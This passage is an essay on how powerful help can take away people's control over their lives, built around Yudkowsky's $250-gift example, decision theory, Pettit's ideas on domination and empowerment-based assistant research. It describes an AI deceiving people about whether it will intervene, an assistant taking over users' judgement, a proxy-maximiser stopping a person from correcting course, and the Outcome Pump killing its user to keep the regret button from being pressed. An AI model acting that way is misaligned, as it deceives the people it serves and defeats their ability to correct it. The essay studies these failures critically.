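*Free to Optimize* describes two ways strong help can go wrong. The help may be so strong that good outcomes no longer depend on your own choices. Or you may think it so reliable that you stop using your own strength.

Yudkowsky's example of lost motivation is a child with a hundred million dollars in a trust fund. The child still has things to do, but the remaining motives may be too weak. He adds that not every child who gets too much help loses motivation, and that the outcome depends on genes as well as upbringing.

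Since motivation depends on what people believe, a helper might pretend that it won't step in when things get bad, and then step in anyway. Yudkowsky remarks that this didn't work well for Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, successive heads of the US central bank, presumably because investors came to expect a rescue. A superintelligence might lie more convincingly. But people can want to steer their lives, not merely believe that they do, and a helper that respects this wish won't deceive them. The helper could instead alter people so that they keep trying even when they expect help. Yudkowsky would rather change people's surroundings first, since changing people is riskier and he would want to do it slowly.

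Either danger can occur without the other. The trust fund weakens the child's motives, but the child can still double the money or lose it, so their choices still affect the outcome. If someone will secretly make up any shortfall, you will work as hard as ever, but your work no longer affects how much you end up with.

### The $250 gift

Yudkowsky illustrates the broken link with an example. An extremely powerful AI studies your mind and your circumstances and predicts that, without its help, you will make $999,750. It wants you to have at least $1,000,000, so it hands you $250. You then earn $999,750, as you would have anyway. How far have you lived by your own strength?

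You supplied 99.975% of the money and the AI supplied 0.025%. But if you had been going to do nothing, the AI would have foreseen this and given you the whole $1,000,000. On that view, your steering was an illusion, because you would have ended up with $1,000,000 however little you did.

A different AI gives you $1,000,000 flat and lets you earn the rest, so you finish with $1,999,750. This AI gave you 4,000 times as much, yet Yudkowsky argues that it interfered less, because every dollar you earned added a dollar to your total.

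To see why, let *e* be your earnings and *g(e)* the gift, so that your final wealth is

W(e) = e + g(e).

If you earn e dollars, the AI that tops you up gives you 1,000,000 − e dollars when e is less than 1,000,000, and nothing otherwise. Your final wealth is therefore $1,000,000 if you earn that much or less, and e dollars if you earn more. With the flat gift, your final wealth is always e + 1,000,000 dollars.

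| What the AI does | You earn $0 | You earn $500,000 | You earn $999,750 | You earn $1,200,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gives $250 whatever you do | $250 | $500,250 | $1,000,000 | $1,200,250 |
| Tops you up to at least $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Gives $1,000,000 whatever you do | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 | $1,999,750 | $2,200,000 |
| Brings you to exactly $1,999,750 | $1,999,750 | $1,999,750 | $1,999,750 | $1,999,750 |

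In the column where you earn $999,750, which is what actually happens, the top two AIs make the same payment and so do the bottom two. An observer who saw only the payment couldn't tell the two AIs in either pair apart. They differ in what they would have paid if you had earned something else.

An extra dollar of earnings raises your final wealth by one dollar plus whatever change it makes to the gift. The size of the gift doesn't matter, only how it changes with your earnings. With a flat gift, each dollar you earn still adds a full dollar to your final wealth. Below $1,000,000, the top-up shrinks by a dollar for every dollar you earn, so earning more doesn't change your final wealth. In an intermediate case, an AI that made up half of any shortfall would give you only $125 in Yudkowsky's example, and each extra dollar you earned would add 50 cents to your final wealth.

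The AI with an exact target removes all your influence over how much money you end up with, but the top-up leaves you some, because Yudkowsky's AI aims for you to have *at least* $1,000,000. Someone able to earn $1,200,000 can still end up richer by working.

One reader of the essay thought the right test was how much you would have made without the AI. By that test, the AI made a difference of $250, and you made nearly all of the money yourself. This is a good measure of how much help you received, but Yudkowsky is asking how much control you have left. The two can differ, and he says the AI with the flat gift "helped you more, but it constrained your destiny less".

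The flat gift doesn't prevent lost motivation, however. If you start with $250 and earn $999,750, you multiply your wealth by 4,000, which is about twelve doublings. If you start with $1,000,000, the same work roughly doubles it once. Someone who values each doubling equally has much less reason to do the work in the second case.

### Fixing the gift or fixing the rule

A defender of the $250 AI could reply that your future still depends on your decisions, because the AI gives you the money and leaves. If you then do no work, you will have $250 rather than $1,000,000.

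This reply holds the gift fixed and varies your effort, which gives the first row of the table. Yudkowsky instead holds the AI's rule fixed, so a different decision by you means a different forecast and gift, which gives the second row. He defends this approach by citing Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969.

In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor sets out two boxes, A and B. You may take only box A or both boxes. Box B always contains $1,000. Box A contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. The predictor has already filled the boxes and can't change their contents.

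Causal decision theory judges an action by what it causes. Your choice can't affect what is already in the boxes, and taking both gets you $1,000 more whether or not the $1,000,000 is there, so the theory recommends taking both. But people who reason this way tend to find the $1,000,000 missing. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) gives the example of a predictor that is right 99% of the time. Someone who takes both boxes gets 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000, or $11,000 on average. Someone who takes one gets 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. According to the paper, causal decision theory goes wrong because it treats the choice and the prediction as independent. Its causal map leaves out the decision procedure that both reflect.

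Yudkowsky would take one box. Yudkowsky and Soares later developed this reasoning into a general theory in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). An agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would lead to the best outcome. If the predictor has worked out what the function will return, the box will be full if the function returns "one box". Similarly, if your decision procedure had returned "don't work", the AI would have known this when it chose the gift, and you would have received $1,000,000.

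The theory has a well-known gap. *On Functional Decision Theory* points out that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to work out what would follow if a mathematical function returned something other than what it does return, which is impossible. It suggests an easier question, which is what would happen if you were the kind of agent who makes the other choice. Being that kind of agent is possible, and this question is enough for the money example, because an AI that tops people up would have given more to someone like you who was going to be idle.

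A causal decision theorist can also accept much of Yudkowsky's conclusion. Suppose you decide at twenty to take life easy, and the AI makes its forecast when you are thirty. Your decision then causes a larger gift, in the ordinary sense of "causes". So both sides agree that nothing you did before the forecast affected your total, provided it kept your expected earnings below $1,000,000. They disagree only about whether what you do afterwards affects it.

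Even that disagreement shrinks if we allow for mistakes in the forecast. If the AI forecasts earnings of *f*, below $1,000,000, and you actually earn *e*, it gives you 1,000,000 − f and your final wealth is

1,000,000 + (e − f).

Your wealth now depends only on the error in the forecast. If the AI predicts that you will earn $999,750 and you earn $900,000, you finish with $900,250. You can still steer, but only through behaviour the AI failed to predict. If its forecasts account for 99% of the variance in people's earnings, their final wealth has a standard deviation only a tenth as large as their earnings do. A perfect forecaster would leave no variation, while a poor one, such as a human helper, would leave plenty even if it used the same rule.

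Yudkowsky argues that an AI could take away your control over your future even if physics already fixes that future. People are part of physics, so when physics produces an outcome through your deliberation and work, you have determined it. He worries about an AI that looks over the alternatives and picks the outcome before you can.

### Dividing the bits

Yudkowsky didn't work out how many bits of steering belong to the helper and how many to the person, so the following illustration is ours. It uses the eight equally likely outcomes from earlier and a person skilled enough to reach the best quarter of whatever outcomes are open. That skill is worth 2 bits.

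Alone, this person can be sure of the second-best outcome or better. A helper that removes the worst four outcomes contributes 1 bit. The person can then reach the single best outcome, because it is the best quarter of the remaining four. The helper's 1 bit and the person's 2 bits add up to the full 3 bits.

A helper that fixes the best outcome contributes all 3 bits of optimisation. The person gets the same result but can no longer influence it.

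| Outcomes the helper leaves open | Helper's bits | Bits left for the person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All eight | 0 | 3 |
| Best four | 1 | 2 |
| Best two | 2 | 1 |
| Best one | 3 | 0 |

Yudkowsky's score for the final outcome is 3 bits in every row if the person makes full use of what is left. It doesn't show whether someone steered their own life or a helper arranged it, so we have to divide the score.

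The division shows who did the narrowing, but not whose narrowing was necessary. If someone can already pick the best of all eight outcomes, a helper who removes the worst four doesn't get them a better one. The helper only does one bit of the narrowing that the person would otherwise have done.

A gain for the helper is a loss for the person only because the list of reachable outcomes stays the same. Suppose instead that there are sixteen equally likely outcomes, and the person can choose freely among only the worst eight. The best of these scores 0.83 bits, since nine of the sixteen are at least as good. A helper then shifts the range so that the person can choose among the best eight. This guarantees at least 1 bit, and the person adds another 3 by choosing the best outcome. The help raises the person's best result from 0.83 bits to 4, and there are still eight outcomes to choose from.

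If you could choose among eight levels of earnings, all below $1,000,000, a flat gift of $1,000,000 would leave you with eight possible levels of final wealth, while a top-up to $1,000,000 would leave you with one.

### Should the helper's reasoning matter?

In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the speaker who counts only the money finds this "a bit scary". You would apparently accept $250 from an AI that had only $250 to give, or from one that hadn't forecast your earnings in such detail, but you would object to the same gift from an AI that was aiming at $1,000,000. A helper would then have to worry about your wealth, its own actions and the exact algorithm it used to choose them. And people who take one box in Newcomb's problem usually say they care only about what works.

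Yudkowsky answers that it depends on what you want. If he were trying to cure cancer, he wouldn't care how it happened or whether he or the AI did it. But if he wants to make a million dollars by his own efforts, he cares partly about how it happens, and a helper that knows what he wants should take that into account. He adds that the algorithm and the action are less separate than they seem, since an AI that was not aiming at exactly $1,000,000 would probably not have handed over exactly $250.

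A commenter improved on this answer by judging the AI on what it would have done if you had worked more or less hard, rather than on its algorithm. The commenter then refined the test to ask whether differences in your actions lead to proportionate differences in the final outcome. In the money example, this is how steeply your final wealth rises with your earnings. Two AIs with entirely different programs are equally acceptable if they follow the same row of the table, and you don't need to inspect the thoughts of either.

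People also quite often care about what someone would have done. Another commenter imagined a man who secretly sets up a machine to shoot a voter if the vote goes against his wishes. The vote goes his way, so the machine does nothing. Most people would still think he had done something seriously wrong, and a court would presumably agree. The comparison is imperfect because the man threatens the voter while the AI offers a benefit, but it shows that an intervention can matter even if it never takes place.

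The philosopher Philip Pettit has made this kind of dependence central to his ethics. *Restating the claims* (Pettit, 2018) argues that love, honesty and respect all require more than good treatment in the actual situation. Someone who tells you the truth only because it is convenient has not given you honesty, because an honest person would also have told you the truth in a range of other circumstances. Respect requires others to leave you room to choose X if you prefer X and Y if you prefer Y. By this standard, an AI that would have cancelled the effect of a different choice has not left you much room, even if it never had to act.

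Hurley's review of Pettit's book *The Robust Demands of the Good* describes Pettit's analogy of a cowboy who controls his herd even though he intervenes only when an animal wanders off. Pettit uses it to explain how a moral principle can guide people who seldom think about it. The AI that tops you up is very like the cowboy. If it expects you to earn exactly $1,000,000, it gives you nothing, but it still makes sure that you won't end up with less.

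Hurley doubts that such facts are all we value. If a procedure like the one in *A Clockwork Orange* conditioned a stranger to do you favours in every circumstance, you might be glad of the favours, but you wouldn't have gained a friend. Andric (2019), in *Consequentialism and Robust Goods*, goes further, arguing that Pettit's theory leads to very implausible judgements of value. But Yudkowsky needs only a small part of the theory, namely that what a helper would have done is one of the things people may reasonably care about. Hurley agrees that merely being well disposed in the actual case does not amount to friendship or respect.

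#### The power to interfere

Pettit's political philosophy can also support a stricter view than Yudkowsky's. On Pettit's account, someone dominates you to the extent that they can interfere arbitrarily in your choices, whether or not they ever do. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, concludes that even a benevolent superintelligence would make people unfree, like pets that run and play only as long as their kind owner allows it. Sparrow thinks it would not help if the AI never wanted to harm us, because it still could.

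Both the AI that gives you a flat gift and the one that tops you up fail this test, since either could change its mind. Sparrow's concern is who has the power to set the rule, while Yudkowsky's is how the rule affects the link between your choices and your future. The flat gift preserves that link only as long as the AI keeps to the rule.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, accepts that a friendly superintelligence would reduce our freedom but denies that this must be bad. Luck objects that Sparrow's argument would also give us reason to hope that God does not exist, yet many people who value freedom hope that God does. Parents also dominate their children, who would be worse off otherwise. Luck then imagines a decadent future humanity that decides to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten its luxuries. It would be better if an AI stopped the attack, even against people's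 wishes. Luck concludes that we should want as much freedom as is compatible with interference for the right reasons.

The aliens example is convincing, but the AI in it intervenes to protect others, so it doesn't show that a helper may decide people's futures for their own benefit. The parents example does involve the child's own good, but Luck accepts that what is permissible with children may not be permissible with adults. Neither example therefore justifies giving extra money to a competent adult who would rather earn it.

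### The route still depends on you

Another objection accepts that the AI's rule is what matters, but denies that the rule takes away your control. One commenter wrote that if you pursue wealth, the AI gives you a pittance and you go on to earn riches, whereas if you do nothing, it gives you a fortune and you live in idleness. These are very different lives, and you decide which to have. The commenter then asked why, if you don't care how you became wealthy, you would care so much about how the AI decided what to give you.

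The objection is right about the two lives. How finely we describe outcomes affects whether they depend on your choice, just as it affects an optimisation score. If an outcome is only a sum of money, the top-up leaves you no control below $1,000,000, but you keep a good deal of control if the outcome includes how you spent the years. Yudkowsky's statement that the future no longer depends on your decisions is too strong, because the AI has taken over your wealth but not other features of the future.

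The dilemma is less successful, because Yudkowsky does care how he becomes wealthy, as he says in his reply about cancer. Someone who wants to become wealthy *through* working doesn't get what they want if the wealth would have arrived anyway. Their work becomes more like a hobby, and some people would be happy with that, particularly if they enjoy the work for its own sake. They lose little from the AI's help. Someone who works to provide for a family loses more, because the family would have been just as well off without the effort.

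### Identical experiences

Toby Ord questioned the position by asking whether you can really be having more fun in one situation than in another if your brain goes through exactly the same states in both. In the money example, if you know nothing about the AI's rule, receiving $250 and earning $999,750 feels the same whether the $250 was a fixed gift or a top-up. So if Yudkowsky is right, something that makes no difference to your experience can make your life go worse.

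Yudkowsky accepted this. By "fun" he meant what is worth having in a life, not a category of brain state. He gave the example of two people in identical brain states who are both in love, one with a real person and the other with a puppet that has no feelings. He thought the first had more of what matters. He said you can study pleasant brain states through the neurology of happiness. But if those states are all you value, the best future would stimulate the brain directly.

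Ord replied that this made more sense, but that "fun theory" was then an odd name for a theory of the good life in which ordinary fun was not what mattered. Yudkowsky insisted on the name because he was asking which things *should* be fun. Other readers suggested capitalising "Fun" to prevent confusion.

The dispute over the word is easy to settle, but people who think only experiences matter will still reject Yudkowsky's view, because they think a secret top-up harms nobody. The best reply came from a commenter who cared about bad things that happen without his knowing. He would not choose to have his knowledge of them erased and call that a success. Many people feel the same about an unfaithful partner or a forged reference, and if they are right, it is hard to see why control over one's own life should be an exception. Someone who would be content with the erasure can still reject this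 argument.

Another commenter suggested that we have this preference because most of the agents that tried to steer our ancestors were selfish, so people who didn't resist would have ended up working for others' benefit. If that is true, the dislike of being steered may be a defence against exploitation that misfires when the helper is on our side. But many things we value, including friendship, may have started out as useful to our ancestors, and we don't usually give them up for that reason. Still, before insisting on our own strength, we might ask whether we would want to do the steering even if we were certain of the helper's motives. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI's motives are as good as they could be, and he would still rather have the flat gift.

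## Ways of helping that leave a person room to steer

A helper can avoid deciding someone's future by improving the rules they live under and then leaving them alone. Yudkowsky proposes this in *Free to Optimize*, using the law as his model. Under *stare decisis*, a court must follow precedent even if the judge would have decided the question differently. Yudkowsky first took this for reverence towards the past, and thought it as foolish as making engineers copy their predecessors' designs. He changed his mind when he learned the usual rationale, which is that people can sign contracts and make plans only if they know how the courts will treat what they do. On this view, the law is there to provide a predictable setting in which people can work towards their own best results, rather than to have judges produce the best possible result in each case.

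Courts that follow precedent are predictable, but they also repeat old mistakes. One reader thought this made it absurd to speak of a justice system. Another thought precedent had a second benefit, because judges who know that their ruling will bind later courts have a reason to look for a good rule instead of favouring the person they like. For example, under such a rule, a good person who carelessly drives into a loathsome but careful one has to pay.

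### Gravity, gods and governments

Yudkowsky suggests that a powerful helper could give people a world with better rules, stable and simple enough for them to understand and use, and otherwise not meddle. He expects people to pray to anything that resembles a god, since they pray whether or not gods exist. But nobody prays to gravity to spare their aeroplane, because gravity doesn't adapt to anyone's needs. People learn how it works and use it for their own purposes. One reader's version was to prevent the worst harms, such as accidental death, illness and asteroid strikes, and let people have fun. Yudkowsky wasn't sure that better rules were the best way to help, but he offered them as a minimum that any alternative should match.

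Such rules could reduce both dangers of strong help, namely that outcomes stop depending on your choices and that you stop trying. A rule that doesn't adapt to you can't cancel the effects of your actions, and it gives you no reason to wait for a special rescue.

The economist Friedrich Hayek made much the same argument about government in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944). He wrote that a government under the rule of law acts by rules that it fixes and announces beforehand, so that people can foresee what it will do. He compared such rules to signposts, and economic planning to ordering people to take a particular road. He argued first that individuals know their own circumstances best, but can use this knowledge only if they can predict the state's actions. They can't do so if the state decides each case on the circumstances of the moment. Second, he argued that a government that knows exactly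 how a measure will affect each person can't avoid choosing between them, so lawmakers can be impartial only if they don't know in advance whom a rule will help.

This second argument is awkward for Yudkowsky's proposal. An AI that can forecast your earnings to the dollar also knows what you will gain from any rule it might adopt. If it is helping only one person, choosing the rule can amount to choosing the outcome. For example, if the AI knows that you will earn $999,750, setting a flat gift of $1,000,000 also sets your total. The best protection is probably to apply one rule to many people. If a million people must all receive the same gift, the AI has only one number to adjust and can't hit a million separate targets. It would still know whom each rule favoured, so it could never be impartial in Hayek's sense.

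### How the form of help changes what effort achieves

Even a stable rule that everyone understands may leave people with little to steer. One commenter compared Yudkowsky's proposal with state benefits, and preferred fixed payments over having an official decide what each person deserves. Another suggested an unconditional income for all. Which of these is chosen greatly affects what people gain by working.

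Suppose a government guarantees everyone $12,000 a year. It could top up earnings to that level, withdrawing a dollar of help for every dollar earned. It could withdraw only 50 cents for every dollar. Or it could pay everyone $12,000 whatever they earn.

| Form of help | Earn $0 | Earn $6,000 | Earn $12,000 | Earn $24,000 | Earn $78,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top-up, fully withdrawn | $12,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $24,000 | $78,000 |
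| Top-up, half withdrawn | $12,000 | $15,000 | $18,000 | $24,000 | $78,000 |
| Unconditional payment | $12,000 | $18,000 | $24,000 | $36,000 | $90,000 |
| Unconditional payment and 50% tax | $12,000 | $15,000 | $18,000 | $24,000 | $51,000 |

Someone who goes from no work to earning $12,000 gains nothing under the first rule, $6,000 under the second and $12,000 under the third. All three rules are easy to understand and predict, so predictability alone doesn't give people control over their incomes. Under the first rule, low earners can see that working won't raise their incomes, so they lose the motive to work as well as that control.

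The table has a fourth row because a government has to raise the money it pays out, whereas Yudkowsky's AI apparently has its own. If the population is five people, one at each level of earnings in the table, the unconditional payments cost $60,000, half of their total earnings. A flat tax of 50% covers this, provided that nobody responds by working less. Each extra dollar of earnings then adds only 50 cents to anyone's income. The four lower earners have the same incomes as they would under the half-withdrawn top-up, and if the top earner paid for that top-up, the two schemes would give all five people the same incomes. We therefore need to look at the payments and the taxes together to judge how much control people have.

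### Objections to help through rules

One reader doubted that good rules could be simple. Gravity acts on mass, but a law of nature against accidental death would have to distinguish an accident from a stunt. Applying it might take something like intelligence, and people would then be living under an alien mind that they couldn't read. The reader thought a helper that at least seemed like a person might be easier to predict. Yudkowsky replied that a judge's reasoning is far more complicated than the equations of electromagnetism, yet people can predict judges because judges think in ways similar to their own. People need to be able to understand the rules, even if they can't understand the process that produced them.

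Yudkowsky admitted that modern legal systems fail this test. In the comments he proposed a constitutional limit, under which one person must be able to read the whole law in a month while sleeping eight hours a night. At 250 words a minute, that allows about seven million words, which hardly anyone could remember. Another commenter offered a one-page tax code with a short list of brackets. A reader asked whether crossing the $40,000 threshold would raise the tax on all of a person's income, costing them $2,000, or only on the part above it. Someone else noted that one popular American tax credit takes up several pages by itself. Yudkowsky's reply shows that understandable rules are possible, but rules that also treat unusual cases fairly tend to get longer.

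A different complaint was that whoever writes the rules still sets the choices. One reader wanted "fundamental choices, not choices within a scheme" that an AI had devised. Such a scheme differs from gravity, which people also didn't choose, because nobody designed gravity knowing what each person would do under it. The complaint is more serious if a scheme removes options than if it only adds them. A ban on dangerous sports removes options, while an unconditional payment from the AI's own money leaves people free to take any job they could have taken before. Letting people amend the rules would help, but it would make the rules less stable.

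A helper could also announce strict rules and secretly soften them. This would deceive people who may not want to be deceived, and it would make the rules useless for planning. Suppose the government announces the unconditional $12,000 but quietly ensures that nobody ends up with less than $24,000. Someone who earns $6,000 expects to have $18,000 but ends up with $24,000, the same as if they had earned nothing.

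Changing people so that they keep working, instead of changing their surroundings, would deal with only one of the two dangers. Under the top-up that shrinks by a dollar for each dollar earned, a person with an unshakeable urge to work would still have $12,000 whether they earned $12,000 or nothing.

### Measuring room to steer

General rules suit a helper that acts on a whole society, but a robot or software assistant works with one person at a time and has to decide what to do next. The usual approach is to work out what the person wants and help them get it. Some researchers instead build helpers that try to increase the person's empowerment without working out what the person wants.

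Empowerment depends on mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If A is the person's action and S is the state that follows,

empowerment = max [H(S) − H(S|A)],

where H(S) is the entropy of the state, H(S|A) is the entropy that remains once we know the action, and the maximum is over all the ways of mixing the available actions.

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with a person in a room whose four doors a robot controls. With every door shut, the person stays in the room whatever they do, so their empowerment is zero. Opening door B lets them stay or leave, which is 1 bit. Also opening door C, which leads somewhere else, gives three possible results, or log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Opening A and D as well adds nothing, because A is too small to get through and D leads to the same place as C.

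Empowerment also depends on how reliably a person's actions produce the intended outcome. If a person has a button for each of two rooms and ends up in the wrong room one time in ten, their empowerment is 0.53 bits. A helper that reduces the errors to one in a hundred raises it to 0.92 bits. If a coin toss picks the room regardless of the button, the person may still end up in either room, but their empowerment is zero.

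Optimisation power measures how highly a result ranks in a preference ordering, while empowerment measures the range of outcomes a person could bring about, regardless of preferences. Someone who can choose freely among eight outcomes has 3 bits of empowerment, but none if a helper has already fixed the best outcome. Empowerment does not capture some differences that people care about. If we look only at final income, a person choosing whether to earn $0, $6,000 or $12,000 has no empowerment under the fully withdrawn top-up and 1.58 bits under each of the other rules in the table. The unconditional payment and the half-withdrawn top-up therefore give equal empowerment, even though, without the tax, work pays twice as well under the unconditional payment.

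### Experiments with empowering helpers

Du and colleagues first tried the idea in a simulation where heavy blocks trapped a person on a grid. A helper could move the blocks but didn't know which square the person wanted to reach. One version of the helper inferred the goal from the person's movements, and another tried to increase the person's empowerment. The researchers tested each version on 100 randomly chosen goals.

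With the person trapped in the centre, the goal-inferring helper always succeeded when one of its two candidate goals was right. It succeeded only 55% of the time when neither was right, and 50% when every square was a candidate. It failed by pushing a block onto the real goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the helper no further clues, and they remained stuck. The empowering helper succeeded every time, but the person took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 with the goal-inferring helper when one of its two candidates was right. So inferring the goal is better when there are few possibilities, and increasing empowerment is safer when the helper may be badly wrong about the goal.

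Twenty people then played *Lunar Lander*, a video game in which the player uses thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags, with a software copilot that could override their controls. Empowerment took too long to calculate during play, so the researchers rewarded the copilot for reaching positions from which ten random sequences of actions ended in widely different places. This is a rough substitute, since chance can also spread the results, as with the coin toss. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% with one trained without the extra reward. They rated their control over the lander at 4.7 out of 7, compared with 3.6, but this difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions they had asked. Players' comments suggest that the copilot steadied the craft partly by taking over some of their sideways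 control.

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) used a version called effective empowerment, which depends on what the person actually does instead of the best possible mix of actions. A helper can learn it by watching the person. But someone who always leaves through door B has zero effective empowerment even when every door is open, because their action is always predictable. The measure therefore makes most sense when goals vary between users or from one occasion to the next.

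Myers and colleagues prove that the reward people obtain, averaged over their possible goals, is at least a constant times the square root of effective empowerment. Quadrupling effective empowerment therefore doubles the guaranteed minimum. The proof assumes that every pattern of rewards is equally likely, that the person can eventually reach every state and tends to choose better actions, and that effective empowerment is measured over a long enough period. The guarantee is an average over possible goals, so it doesn't show that the help will suit any particular person.

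They tested their helper in *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game, with a simulated partner trained to imitate human players. The helper scored 72.0, 8.4 and 91.3 in three kitchens, while a helper that acted at random scored 59.4, 6.0 and 69.3. Du and colleagues' method did no better than random in any kitchen and scored only 5.1 in the last, so a poor estimate of empowerment can be worse than none. In one kitchen, the new helper waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although a second pot was nearly full. Following its partner's lead appears to have slowed the work.

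#### Stopping where the programmer has a choice

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) covers assistants that suggest code as someone types, and its study included real programmers. Such suggestions often begin well but run on into a wrong guess, which the programmer has to repair. The paper's method trains an assistant to write the predictable parts and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make.

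To find those points, a language model reads existing programs and estimates the probability of each next piece of text. The assistant learns to write the longest passage whose total probability stays above 2^(−η), where η is a threshold in bits. Suppose the threshold is 1 bit, so the total probability must stay above one half, and the next four pieces have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The running product is 0.95, 0.86, 0.68 and then 0.21, so the assistant learns to stop after the third piece.

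When another language model played the programmer, these assistants on average nearly tripled the share of difficult problems solved, compared with conventionally trained ones. Ellis and colleagues then had 18 people attempt a Python problem for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, without telling them which was which. One used the new method, and the other was the untrained model with a limit on the length of its suggestions.

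| | New method | Untrained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

Fourteen of the 18 people said they would enjoy using the new assistant more. Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance. People rejected over 90% of the suggestions from both assistants, so they may have preferred the new one mainly because it interrupted less. We can't tell from these figures whether people felt more in control of their programs, or whether simply limiting how often the old assistant made suggestions would have pleased them as much.

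The method also treats a predictable decision as one the person needn't make. This is reasonable for closing a bracket, but people's most important choices can be predictable too. A friend may be 99% sure you will accept a marriage proposal, but you would still want to answer it yourself. In Yudkowsky's example of the $250 gift, the AI can predict a lifetime's earnings. A helper that took over everything it could predict would leave that person almost nothing to do.

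### When people don't want more options

Du and colleagues found that if they gave empowerment too much weight, the *Lunar Lander* copilot kept the craft hovering even though the player wanted to land. It did this because a hovering craft can still go almost anywhere, unlike one that has landed. Similarly, on the drive to the airport, a friend who tried to maximise the number of places the visitor could reach that evening would never let the visitor board the plane.

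Carrying out almost any plan uses up options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who have a child and can no longer travel as freely. Nobody would want an assistant to discourage the couple for that reason. Du and colleagues suggest that a helper should pursue a person's goal when it is clear and otherwise keep their options open. This seems right, but it brings back the need to infer what the person wants, which empowerment was meant to avoid.

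A helper also has to decide whose options count. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes simulations in which assisting a user disempowered a bystander. The bystander's different actions led to different futures without assistance, but all led to the same future with a trained assistant. Myers and colleagues add that reversing the sign in their method would produce a tool for reducing an opponent's power.

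### Handing over judgement to AI assistants

People may ask a helper to decide for them, however much room it leaves them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked for Anthropic.

They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. This differs from empowerment measured in bits, because a prisoner with few options can still be empowered in this sense by understanding the situation and acting on their own values. Losing a skill isn't necessarily disempowering, as when satellite navigation replaces steering by the stars, and neither is deferring to somebody else.

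Since a conversation seldom reveals a person's real values, the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A language model rated each relevant conversation on a four-step scale from none to severe. A severe case might involve Claude confirming a delusion, a user relying on it systematically for moral judgements, or a user handing over many decisions in different parts of life. Anthropic published these rates:

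| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software. The figures are approximate. The model's rating was within one step of a human's in over 95% of test cases, but on a four-step scale it could still often have confused moderate with severe.

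Signs that the distortion had actually happened were rarer. About five conversations in 10,000 showed users adopting false beliefs, and about two in 10,000 showed them acting against their own values, often by sending a message Claude had drafted, which they later regretted. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret a message may never tell the assistant.

Most of these users willingly let the assistant direct them. They asked what to do, whether they were in the wrong or what to write to a partner, and usually accepted the answer. In some conversations Claude wrote out dozens of romantic messages in full and told the user how many hours to wait before sending them. In Yudkowsky's terms, these users had slack and asked the helper to take it up. An assistant that refused would leave them more to decide, but it would also override their decision to ask. Sharma and colleagues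 suggest that it could instead direct people back to their own values or ask whether they really want a verdict.

Users' ratings aren't a reliable sign of the problem. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of positive ratings than average. Ratings were below average where users seemed to have acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own, but above average where they had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. Moderate and severe cases became more common in this sample between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't tell whether this was because Claude, its users or the kind of person who leaves a rating had changed.

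Developers often train assistants with a preference model, which predicts which responses people will prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt an assistant into taking over a user's judgement. They generated 32 responses to each prompt and used the preference model to pick the best of N responses. Increasing N made little difference to how often the chosen response took over the user's judgement.

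## When the helper works from a faulty estimate of what is wanted

Someone who estimates the driving time for ten routes to the airport and takes the shortest has probably picked a route they underestimated, so the drive will tend to take longer than they expect. A friend driving a visitor can misjudge the traffic in the same way, and can also be wrong about where the visitor wants to go. If the flight leaves from the city's other airport, finding a faster route to the wrong one doesn't help the visitor.

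A person acting alone has one preference ordering, and their errors are about the world. A helper deals with two orderings, the other person's and its own estimate of it. The estimate is a proxy, meaning something a process optimises in place of the real aim.

People also use proxies for their own aims. One commenter on Armstrong's essay *All I know is Goodhart* imagines someone who dances to be happy, although something else would make them happier. They lose some time, but they can notice the mistake and stop. A separate agent told to maximise their dancing has a reason to prevent them from stopping.

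### A wish granted literally

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with the Outcome Pump, a fictional device that resets time. Your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and you can't go in because you use a wheelchair. The pump can't take instructions in English, so you identify her with a photograph and make a reset less likely the further she gets from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. The pump has a button for regretting a wish, but it also makes futures in which the user presses that button extremely unlikely, so a burning beam kills you before you can reach it.

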